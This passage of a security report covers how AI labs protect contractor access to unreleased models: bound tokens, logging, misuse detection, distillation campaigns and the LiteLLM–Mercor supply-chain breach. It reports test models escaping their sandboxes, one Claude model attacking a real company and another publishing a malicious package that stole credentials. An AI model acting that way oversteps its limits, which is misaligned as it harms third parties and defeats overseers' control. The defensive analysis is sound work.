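To protect the requests themselves, a lab can issue sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with a private key on the rightful user's device. One way to do this uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate that links it to a public key. In mutual TLS, the user's program presents a certificate as well. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, set out how to tie a token to that certificate. For a tester at a vendor, it would work as follows:

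1. The tester's program creates a private key and a certificate containing the matching public key. The private key stays on the tester's computer.
2. The program connects to the lab's login server, presents the certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the private key. This proves that it has the key.
3. The login server issues a token and links it to a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents.
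4. The program connects to the model's server using the same certificate and sends the token with its question.
5. The model's server calculates the fingerprint of the certificate on that connection and compares it with the one linked to the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

A thief who copies only the token fails at the last step. Copying the certificate, which is public, doesn't help either, because the thief can't produce the signature without the private key.

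The model's server has to request a certificate before it receives the token, so it can't use the token to determine whether a certificate is needed. Campbell and colleagues expect services to require certificates for a whole server or to put protected material at a separate address. A lab could easily give contractors a separate address for restricted models. Small evaluators would not need to buy certificates, since the method also works with certificates they generate and sign themselves.

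The lab has to require certificate-bound tokens, because the setting for them is off by default. If a program that normally uses them connects without a certificate, the login server may return an error or issue an ordinary token. If the lab chooses to issue ordinary tokens to avoid support calls, thieves can get around the protection.

### DPoP, step by step

Certificates are awkward for people who use a model through a web browser. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a method that puts the proof inside each web request instead:

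1. The tester's program creates a private key and a public key. It asks the login server for a token and attaches a proof, a short message signed with the private key.
2. The login server checks the proof and ties the token to the public key.
3. Each time the program sends a request to the model's server, it signs a new proof. This contains the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
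4. The model's server checks the signature, the time and the address. It also checks that the proof matches the token and that both belong to the same key. If anything is wrong, it refuses the request.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a new proof. Someone who captures a whole request also gets a proof, but it works only at one address and should expire within seconds or minutes. A server can record each proof's identifier and reject repeats, although this is difficult when requests are spread across many servers that don't share their records.

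A DPoP proof does not cover the body of a request, which for an AI model often includes the model's name as well as the question. Two requests to the same address for different models could therefore use the same kind of proof. DPoP can't replace the list of models each key may use, and the server still has to check the model's name separately.

Fett and colleagues also describe how the rightful user can defeat the system by signing proofs with future dates and copying them to another computer. They give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. A contractor could similarly prepare a few hundred proofs on an approved laptop and send them, with the token, to a friend.

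The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent random value that it supplied. The contractor can't know future values, so proofs signed in advance stop working when the server changes the value. If the lab doesn't use such values, it should at least issue short-lived tokens. Each proof contains a hash of one token, so proofs signed in advance become useless when that token expires.

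Malware is harder to stop. If the private key is in protected hardware, malware on the tester's computer can't copy it but may be able to use it to sign new proofs while the tester is online. This is still better than losing an API key, which works until it expires or someone revokes it. The thief loses most of the access when somebody cleans the infected computer or switches it off.

A dishonest contractor can deliberately share access by passing friends' questions through the approved laptop, as the Sora testers could have done. But all those requests must pass through one device registered to one person, and the lab can cut off that device without interrupting anyone else.

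## Logging and detecting misuse

A lab can cut off a dishonest contractor's device only after the lab notices the misuse. The server accepts the contractor's requests as valid, so the lab has to find the misuse in its logs, the records its servers keep of each request.

### What a log should contain

Suppose the tester known to the lab as t-7f3a sends a question to an unreleased model at 2:14 in the morning. A useful log entry would have these fields:

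| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | t-7f3a | Whom should the vendor ask about this? |
| Credential | Key number 41 | Which key should the lab revoke? |
| Device | Registered laptop | Does the vendor know this computer? |
| Network | The vendor's gateway | Where did the request come from? |
| Model | The unreleased model | Was the tester assigned to it? |
| Time | 02:14 | Was the tester working then? |
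| Amount | 3,200 words returned | How much could the user have copied? |
| Content, where allowed | The question and answer | What did the user ask for and get? |

The log should identify each key by a number, not by the secret string. It should also include refused requests. Someone guessing the names of unreleased models may cause dozens of errors before one guess works, and a log of only successful requests would miss all the failed guesses.

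The text of prompts and responses is the most revealing field in a log, and it costs little to store. At about six kilobytes each, the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms would fit on one ordinary hard disk, taking up 800 gigabytes. The main obstacle to storing the text is that the people who write the prompts may not want the lab to keep them.

### Noticing, reconstructing and proving

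To detect misuse, a lab has to promptly compare actual use with expected use, which often takes only a few logged fields. A daily chart of spending by key would probably have exposed the theft of METR's key much sooner. Logs only help if someone reviews them, however. Anthropic learned of the contractors' use of Mythos Preview from an outside tip, according to The Next Web, although its own service had been answering their requests.

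Reconstructing past misuse is slow and requires complete records that go back far enough. When a faulty setting stopped alerts from being logged on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the company could check for misuse only because it had kept the raw transcripts. A lab can catch this kind of fault early by sending a harmless test message every day that should trigger an alert, then checking that the alert arrives.

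Proving who was responsible is harder still, because people share accounts and lend keys. The lab may need other evidence, such as files on the tester's laptop. It also has to show that nobody changed the log. One way to show this is to send the vendor a hash of each day's entries. If anyone later edits an entry, the log will no longer match the hash.

### Signs of a shared or stolen credential

Simultaneous sessions in distant places are a strong sign that two people are using one credential. If requests using a tester's key arrive from London at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40, the tester would have had to travel almost 11,000 kilometres in 40 minutes. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a VPN that makes a computer in London appear to be in Singapore, or a script the tester left running on a rented server. If a vendor sends all its requests through one gateway, the lab sees the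 same address for everyone, and only the vendor can check for this sign.

A new device or network is weaker evidence, because contractors replace laptops and travel. A change in working hours is weaker still, since contractors may work late to meet a deadline. The total number of active hours per day is more informative, because a key that is active for 20 hours a day, all week, is being used either by a program or by several people.

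Comparing a user's requests with their assignment can reveal misuse even when they use the right device and keep normal hours. If a lawyer hired to write questions about contracts starts asking for code that scans networks, someone should find out why. To automate this check, the lab needs to know each person's assignment, which is usually in the vendor's project records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would need about three weeks to send 10,000. The account also had a randomly generated email address, and its operator signed in through proxies used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

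Theft tends to change a key's usage suddenly, so a detector that compares each week with previous ones has a fair chance of catching it. Sharing is harder to detect this way if two contractors have used the key since its first day, because the detector will treat their combined usage as normal. Comparing the key with others on the same project works better, because two people will usually produce about twice as much work as one.

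A stolen key can stay in use for weeks. In one case in the same report, hackers stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has issued 2,000 credentials to outsiders, and people misuse four of them in a given month. The lab has a detector that catches 90% of misused credentials and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 misused credentials on average, and 0.01 × 1,996 = 20 innocent ones. That makes about 24 alarms, of which fewer than four are real. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

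3.6 / (3.6 + 19.96) = 15%

Properly used credentials outnumber misused ones by 499 to one, so most of the detector's alarms are false even if it wrongly flags only 1% of the properly used ones. That 1% also has to be the rate for the whole month. If the detector ran every day and wrongly flagged 1% each time, it would produce about 600 false alarms a month.

Automatically revoking every flagged credential would therefore cut off about 20 innocent people to stop fewer than four culprits. A lab would do better to investigate each alarm first. At an hour each, 24 alarms would take one person three days, which a large lab can easily spare.

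The lab could also reduce the false alarms:

| | Misused credentials flagged | Innocent credentials flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| Detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 3.6 | 2 | 64% |
| Original detector plus a second check | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |

The second check in the last row confirms 90% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A contractor on a business trip may appear on a new network, at unusual hours and on a borrowed device, so both checks could wrongly flag the same person.

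The lab could also treat the most dangerous credentials separately. If only 50 of the 2,000 give access to a model under restricted release, a 1% error rate produces one false alarm every two months. For those 50, the lab could use a much more sensitive detector or suspend access before investigating.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that looks real but gives access to nothing. The lab's server raises an alarm whenever someone tries it. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, almost every alarm means that someone has been trying keys they found.

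The lab might put one decoy key in a vendor's code repository, another in its set-up guide and a third in a settings file on a test server. If each decoy is different, an alarm also shows where the intruder found it. A lab with ten vendors could give each a different set and learn which vendor had the leak before any real key was misused.

Some alarms will still have harmless causes. A new employee may try the decoy by mistake, and security researchers test keys they find in public, as Demir and colleagues did. A decoy also won't detect a contractor lending out a real key, because neither the contractor nor the borrower has any reason to try the decoy.

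Decoy model names might catch people like the Discord group. A lab could invent several names that follow its old naming pattern but belong to no model. Anyone who requested one with a contractor's valid key would probably be guessing, and the log would show which key they used. The group might have guessed the real name first, but a program trying hundreds of names would almost certainly hit a decoy.

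### Linking 24,000 accounts

Sometimes no single account looks suspicious, and the lab can find the misuse only by comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

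The companies used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic linked the accounts partly through network addresses and request metadata (details about a request other than its text). Other AI companies had seen some of the same users on their own services.

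| Company | Exchanges | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Repeated prompts also revealed the campaigns. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

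The evidence that the accounts were working together is convincing, since unrelated accounts rarely share payment methods and timing. It is harder for outsiders to judge which companies were behind them, because the announcement describes the metadata but doesn't include it. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it had a political interest in the result. Some of the signs are weak by themselves. For example, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

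By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies, including the original three. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

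Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign of Alibaba's size, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as in all three February campaigns together, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million.

These were fraudulent customer accounts, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The same methods could reveal that several contractors had sold their keys to one reseller, but they would also flag honest evaluators. Like a copying campaign, an automated evaluation sends huge numbers of similar prompts on a narrow subject and often asks for the model's reasoning. Evaluators could avoid many false alarms by telling the lab when they plan a large run and which service account it will use.

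### Finding incidents months later

Stored logs let a lab check past activity when it learns of a new problem. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

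The evidence had been in the logs for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set. Staff found that set in August while collecting records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

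A simple scan followed by a careful review is also a sensible way to search contractors' logs. The scan could look for unassigned models or unknown networks, and the review could examine the few entries it flags. But neither can recover records the lab has already deleted. If Anthropic had kept these transcripts for only 30 days, the January incident would have disappeared from its records by March.

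Outsiders may still have to trust the lab's reading of its logs. In a letter of 2 September, US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had said in July that it was withholding most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. An independent investigator with access to the records, as METR has in this case, can address both concerns better than publishing the logs or keeping them secret.

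### Prompts that the lab should not read

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their prompts from the lab. If secret test questions entered the lab's training data, a later model could score well by reproducing memorised answers. The lab could also learn which weakness an evaluator was investigating and prepare a defence before the findings came out. Business customers may also have legal duties, because strict rules govern who may see banks' non-public information and law firms' privileged documents.

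Many customers want zero data retention, under which the service analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. Such analysis can catch a single request for help with a weapon, but not a pattern across hundreds of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) finds a better-grounded reason for the change in Anthropic's August risk report. According to the report, attackers had used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together.

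For outside evaluators, a lab could log every field except the content of prompts and answers. Most signs of a shared or stolen key, such as simultaneous sessions and unfamiliar devices, do not depend on what the user typed. The evaluator would store the content and hand it over in circumstances set out in its contract. The lab's server could keep a hash of each exchange so that the lab could later check whether anyone had altered the evaluator's copy. The lab would not be able to notice work that fell outside the assignment, so the evaluator would have to watch for it. For a model without safeguards, where one answer could do serious harm, the lab might reasonably insist on logging more.

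### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The 30-day rule made it difficult for many companies to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. After they objected, Anthropic announced an alternative in September 2026 (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim, in August.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that lets customers store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Any warnings go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud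 provider charges for storage.

This works well for a bank that wants to catch a thief using its key, because the bank knows its own staff and has every reason to act on a warning. But the bank also has to provide people to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer is now responsible for the queue of alerts. By the earlier arithmetic, most of those alerts could be false, and a small company might soon stop reading them.

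The system suits a data vendor less well. If a worker there shares access to a lab's unreleased model, the warning goes to the vendor, which might lose its contract if it told the lab. A lab that used such a system for contractors would need its own copy of any warning about a restricted model, even if it never saw the prompts.

Customers store the data themselves and also decide how long to keep it, according to The Stack. A customer that deletes it quickly might have nothing left when a leak is discovered months later. Anthropic does not explain whether its systems can compare data held by different customers. If they can't, a reseller who spread requests across keys stolen from many companies would be harder to find, because Anthropic exposed the copying campaigns by linking accounts.

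Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no stored conversations from those customers to search for signs of a stolen key.

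## How one vendor's failure reaches several labs

Even a lab that logs every request to its own servers can be unaware of a break-in at one of its vendors. In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits experts to train models for several competing labs. The attack had started with a free security scanner that Mercor may never have used.

### Suppliers and their suppliers

Supply-chain risk is the risk that a failure at a supplier will harm the organisations that depend on it. The supplier may be a company they pay, such as a data vendor, or a group of programmers whose free software they use.

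Suppose a lab gives a data vendor a key to an unreleased model, and the vendor stores the key on a server that also runs another company's program. That program can read the key, so the lab, like the vendor, now has to trust the people who wrote it. They are a fourth party, a supplier of the lab's supplier. The lab has no contract with them and probably can't identify them.

Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same supplier, so one failure can hurt them all at once. In 2023, the ransomware gang Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations holding data on nearly 100 million people, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). AI labs are exposed to this risk at two levels, because they share data vendors and those vendors share software.

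### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free code library that connects programs to models from different companies. A vendor that works for three labs can use it to send requests to all three, so a computer that runs LiteLLM may well hold keys from each lab.

The hacking group TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The group compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically when they prepared releases.

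*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes what LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer think went wrong. Their system did not specify which version of the Trivy scanner to use, so it picked up the poisoned one. The scanner also ran in the same environment as the steps that published new releases, where it could read the long-lived publishing credentials even though it did not need them.

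One of the credentials the hackers obtained allowed its holder to publish on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. It was a bearer credential, so PyPI accepted the hackers' uploads as LiteLLM's own. The hackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded both directly to PyPI and did not change the code on GitHub. A programmer who read the GitHub code before installing the package would therefore have found nothing wrong.

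In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The malware gathered API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to servers. It then encrypted them and sent them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

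Datadog Security Labs and LiteLLM both date the upload to 24 March. The Next Web gives 27 March, but that is the day the same campaign poisoned another package, a telephone tool called Telnyx.

### How long the poisoned versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it.

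PyPI's figure is more convincing. It runs the site, and it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, far above the roughly 1,700 that LiteLLM normally gets across all versions. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version. The rest are pinned to a version someone specified in advance. Pinning protected everyone who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server image. The number of victims is much harder to estimate than the number of downloads, because a company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

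A vendor that checked only installs from the 40 minutes after the upload could have wrongly concluded that it was safe. LiteLLM told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes a computer ignore any package version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both poisoned versions, because PyPI blocked them within three hours. Setting one up takes a vendor almost no effort, but it delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception. It would not stop malware that stayed hidden for more than three days. If every user waited, fewer people would report bad packages early, so PyPI would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads.

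LiteLLM's developers have since separated security scans from publishing and are moving to short-lived publishing credentials. Once both changes are in place, a compromised scanner would have access to little worth stealing.

### A day to replace every credential

The security company Wiz studied how TeamPCP used the credentials it stole, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarises the findings. The group tested the credentials with TruffleHog, the same tool that Demir and colleagues used to find keys on websites. It was exploring the victim's cloud account within 24 hours of confirming that a credential worked.

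A company that had installed the malware therefore had roughly a day to replace every credential on the infected computer, which many would struggle to do. CISA took longer than that to disable some of its leaked keys, even though it could see which ones were in the repository. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on an affected machine as exposed, which is the safe assumption but also the most disruptive.

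### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

On 31 March, Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Hartman calls Mercor the first victim of the campaign to officially acknowledge a breach. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said the company had acted promptly and that outside investigators were at work. She declined to tell TechCrunch whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data.

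By then Lapsus$, an extortion gang, had claimed on its website that it had Mercor's data. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* describes the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan and Hartman put it at about four terabytes. It is unclear how the gang got the data. Researchers at Wiz believe TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have stolen the credentials and the other used them.

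Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete and again traced the incident to LiteLLM. The company acknowledged in a notice on its website that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

| Statement | Where it comes from | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
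| The incident compromised sensitive personal data | Mercor's notice | Confirmed |
| The thieves took about four terabytes | Lapsus$ | Claimed, with samples |
| They got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
| The data included labs' training methods | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
| The data showed how Anthropic named its models | One source, speaking to Bloomberg | Unconfirmed |

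The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the samples are genuine, Lapsus$ had at least some of Mercor's data, but the samples don't show how much.

The size of the theft is a poor measure of what the labs lost. Lapsus$ described the haul as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The interviews and documents make up nearly three quarters of the total, and their theft is bad for the contractors. A class action filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. But information that is sensitive for a lab, such as a list of its model names or its instructions for grading answers, might take up only a few kilobytes.

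Any lab that had given Mercor an API key should have revoked it without waiting for the investigation, which took almost three months. The malware was designed to collect keys, and people often paste keys into chat messages and tickets. No public account reports that the thieves took a lab's key from Mercor, but a lab could not safely have relied on that in April.

### How the labs responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Wired. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article on 4 April, although the article's summary mentions an investigation at Anthropic.

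The labs worried more about exposing their training methods than about the contractors' personal data. A data vendor knows which questions a lab pays for, how it wants workers to grade the answers, and what it rejects. The Next Web argues that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than the method behind it. Since Mercor worked for several rivals, one theft could have revealed the methods of all of them. Meta's decision to stop suggests it took this risk seriously, but it may have acted as a precaution before it knew what had leaked.

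Pausing work keeps new information away from a vendor whose systems may still have an intruder, but it doesn't stop the intruder from using information already copied. To prevent that, a lab has to revoke the vendor's keys and change whatever the stolen files could help someone guess, such as the addresses of its models. A lab that did both and confirmed that the intruder was gone could reasonably keep working with the vendor, as OpenAI did.

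The breach seems to have done Mercor limited commercial damage. Dina reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach but was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. If vendors can grow this fast after a serious breach, fear of losing customers may not be enough to make them spend heavily on security.

### From Mercor to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week after Mercor's confirmation. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes an extract in which Bloomberg's source said Mercor's data helped the Discord group find the model. If the source is right, a poisoned scanner helped strangers reach a restricted model, through LiteLLM and then Mercor, in under three weeks.

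The link is plausible but rests on that one person's account. The breach probably made the guess easier, but the group's bots were also gathering clues from public websites, so the group might have worked out Anthropic's naming format without Mercor's data.

Neither the naming format nor the contractor's credential would have been enough alone, so a lab that assessed each leak separately might have judged both minor.

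### OpenCode's stored keys

The LiteLLM malware stole companies' keys from their own computers. Hackers can also attack a service that stores keys for many customers. OpenCode is a free programming assistant that works with models from several companies. Customers of its online service, OpenCode Console, could save their own OpenAI or Anthropic keys in a workspace, and OpenCode would use those keys to send requests.

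On 16 October 2026, someone got into an old OpenCode system that the company was retiring, according to *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. OpenCode emailed the affected customers the next day to warn that the intruder might have their keys. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) adds that these could include Google Gemini keys. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Without the total number of users, that percentage doesn't show how many keys leaked.

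Customers' reports suggest that someone used stolen keys. One customer reported $400 in unauthorised charges on an Anthropic account. Another reported that Google had billed them about €200 and suspended their project for excessive use. OpenCode linked the incident to a large distillation attack but gave few details. Hundreds of stolen keys would suit such an attack well, because the attacker could spread requests among them and draw less attention to each one.

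Some customers had received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode's email arrived. The labs could see a sudden jump in requests on a key even though the theft had happened on someone else's system. This is a good reason to set usage alerts on every key, including those a lab gives to contractors.

Customers had to disable each exposed key at the provider that issued it, because deleting it from OpenCode would have left the thief's copy working. OpenCode held only a copy of each key, and the list of valid keys was on the provider's servers. A customer who had saved keys from three providers had to disable them at all three. OpenCode said it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on remedies. If it gave each company a list of the exposed keys that company had issued, the company could disable them all at once without waiting for customers to act.

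The reported victims were ordinary customers, not contractors testing unreleased models. But a tester could easily save a lab's key in a service like this for convenience. The service would then become a fourth party, and the lab would probably learn about it only after a breach. The old system also shows why vendors should delete stored keys as soon as they stop using a system, instead of waiting until they switch it off.

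### One testing firm and three labs

A shared vendor can cause problems at several labs without losing an API key. Irregular, a firm that builds hacking tests for AI models, was the partner in the cases where Claude models broke into real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI and Meta have also confirmed incidents involving the firm.

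These incidents came from a misconfigured test environment with a live internet connection, not from a leaked key. Irregular described the incidents at the three labs as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In one of Anthropic's cases, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. OpenAI's model compromised a website in the same way. The two labs may have run the same exercise, though neither has confirmed this.

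Another of Anthropic's cases resembled the LiteLLM attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Anthropic says Claude collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. TeamPCP had hijacked a popular package, whereas Claude created a new one under a name mentioned in the exercise. Both attacks took credentials from computers that automatically trusted PyPI.

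Sharing a vendor can also help labs find a problem. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, three days after finding its first incidents. Irregular could then correct the environment for all its clients, and any client it told could search its own records. When Martin asked in August whether other clients had been affected, Irregular declined to go into details.

### The arithmetic of shared vendors

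Suppose a lab has twenty vendors, each with a 3% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.97^20 = 46%

Over three years, the chance of a breach at one or more vendors rises to 84%. The 3% figure is hypothetical, but at any similar rate, a lab with many vendors should expect a breach at one of them, even if every vendor is fairly careful.

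Now suppose three labs each need one vendor. They could hire three different companies or all use the same one.

| | Three separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a breach reaches at least one lab | 8.7% | 3% |
| Chance that breaches reach all three labs | 0.003% | 3% |
| Average number of labs affected per year | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Sharing a vendor leaves each lab's own risk at 3% and makes a year with no breach more likely, but any breach reaches all three labs together. This may not matter much to a single lab, but it matters more to a government worried about several advanced models leaking at once, and to a thief, who can get three labs' secrets with one break-in.

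The 3% risk might change too. A vendor with three famous customers attracts more hackers, but it also earns more and can afford a better security team. If sharing raised the vendor's risk to 9%, the labs would lose even the advantage in the table's first row.

The weakest assumption is that breaches are independent, because vendors that look unrelated may use the same software. Suppose that in a given year each of the twenty vendors has a 2% chance of a breach from its own mistakes, and there is also a 1% chance that hackers poison a tool they all use and breach them all. Each vendor's total risk is still almost exactly 3%. The chance of at least one breach falls to 34%, but the chance of all twenty being breached in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%. Hiring more vendors doesn't protect the lab against an attack on a tool they all use. The LiteLLM attack was a milder version,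 since it hit only those who installed the package during a particular few hours.

A lab can reduce the 46% chance of a breach to 26% by cutting the number of vendors from twenty to ten or by halving each vendor's risk, but both are expensive. It is probably cheaper to keep all twenty vendors and give only three of them access to unreleased models, which leaves an 8.7% chance that at least one of those three is breached. The other seventeen could still leak information that helps an intruder, as Mercor reportedly did, so the lab should also limit what it tells them about models they don't work on.

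## Vetting contractors, contracts and the end of access

A lab that lets only three of its twenty vendors use unreleased models has to decide which three. It can question those companies and read their audit reports, but it will meet few of their workers, so it relies on each vendor to hire honest people, pass on the lab's rules and tell the lab when a worker leaves.

### What a security certificate covers

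A lab would normally ask who owns the vendor, which subcontractors it uses, where its workers live and what breaches it has had. A past breach need not rule a vendor out. Mercor's breach, for example, began with third-party software. The changes a vendor made after a breach are probably more informative than the breach itself.

Most vendors answer security questions with a certificate. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report assesses the design of those controls on one date. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a Type II report confirms that "specific, scoped controls operated effectively during a defined observation window". ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working process for identifying and treating risks in the parts of the company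 it covers.

Suppose a vendor's SOC 2 report covers its payroll website from January to June. In September, a lab gives the vendor a key, and the vendor stores it on a new server for testing models. Even if the report is accurate, it provides no evidence about that server. Reports can also leave out the controls of the vendor's own suppliers. The lab should therefore read the full report to find out which systems, dates and suppliers it covers and which tests failed.

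The lab should also ask the audit firm whether it tested the evidence itself. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, of faking its customers' compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve allegedly fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved it without proper tests. If so, hundreds of companies may be relying on worthless reports. Delve denies faking evidence and points out that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports. That separation protects a customer only if the auditors test the evidence themselves, and deepdelver disputes that they did.

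One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose poisoned software led to the Mercor breach. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would renew its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* confirms that the new SOC 2 report is ready. The renewal doesn't prove that the old certificates were false, because any company whose customers had begun to doubt its certificates would want new ones.

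Even an honest audit might not have prevented the LiteLLM attack. An auditor would have noticed the exposed publishing credentials only if the audit covered the release system and checked what the security scanner could read. A lab that depends on a particular safeguard, such as separate keys for each worker, has to ask about it directly.

### Checks on the worker

A vendor can check a worker in several ways before giving them access:

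| Check | What it can reveal | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|
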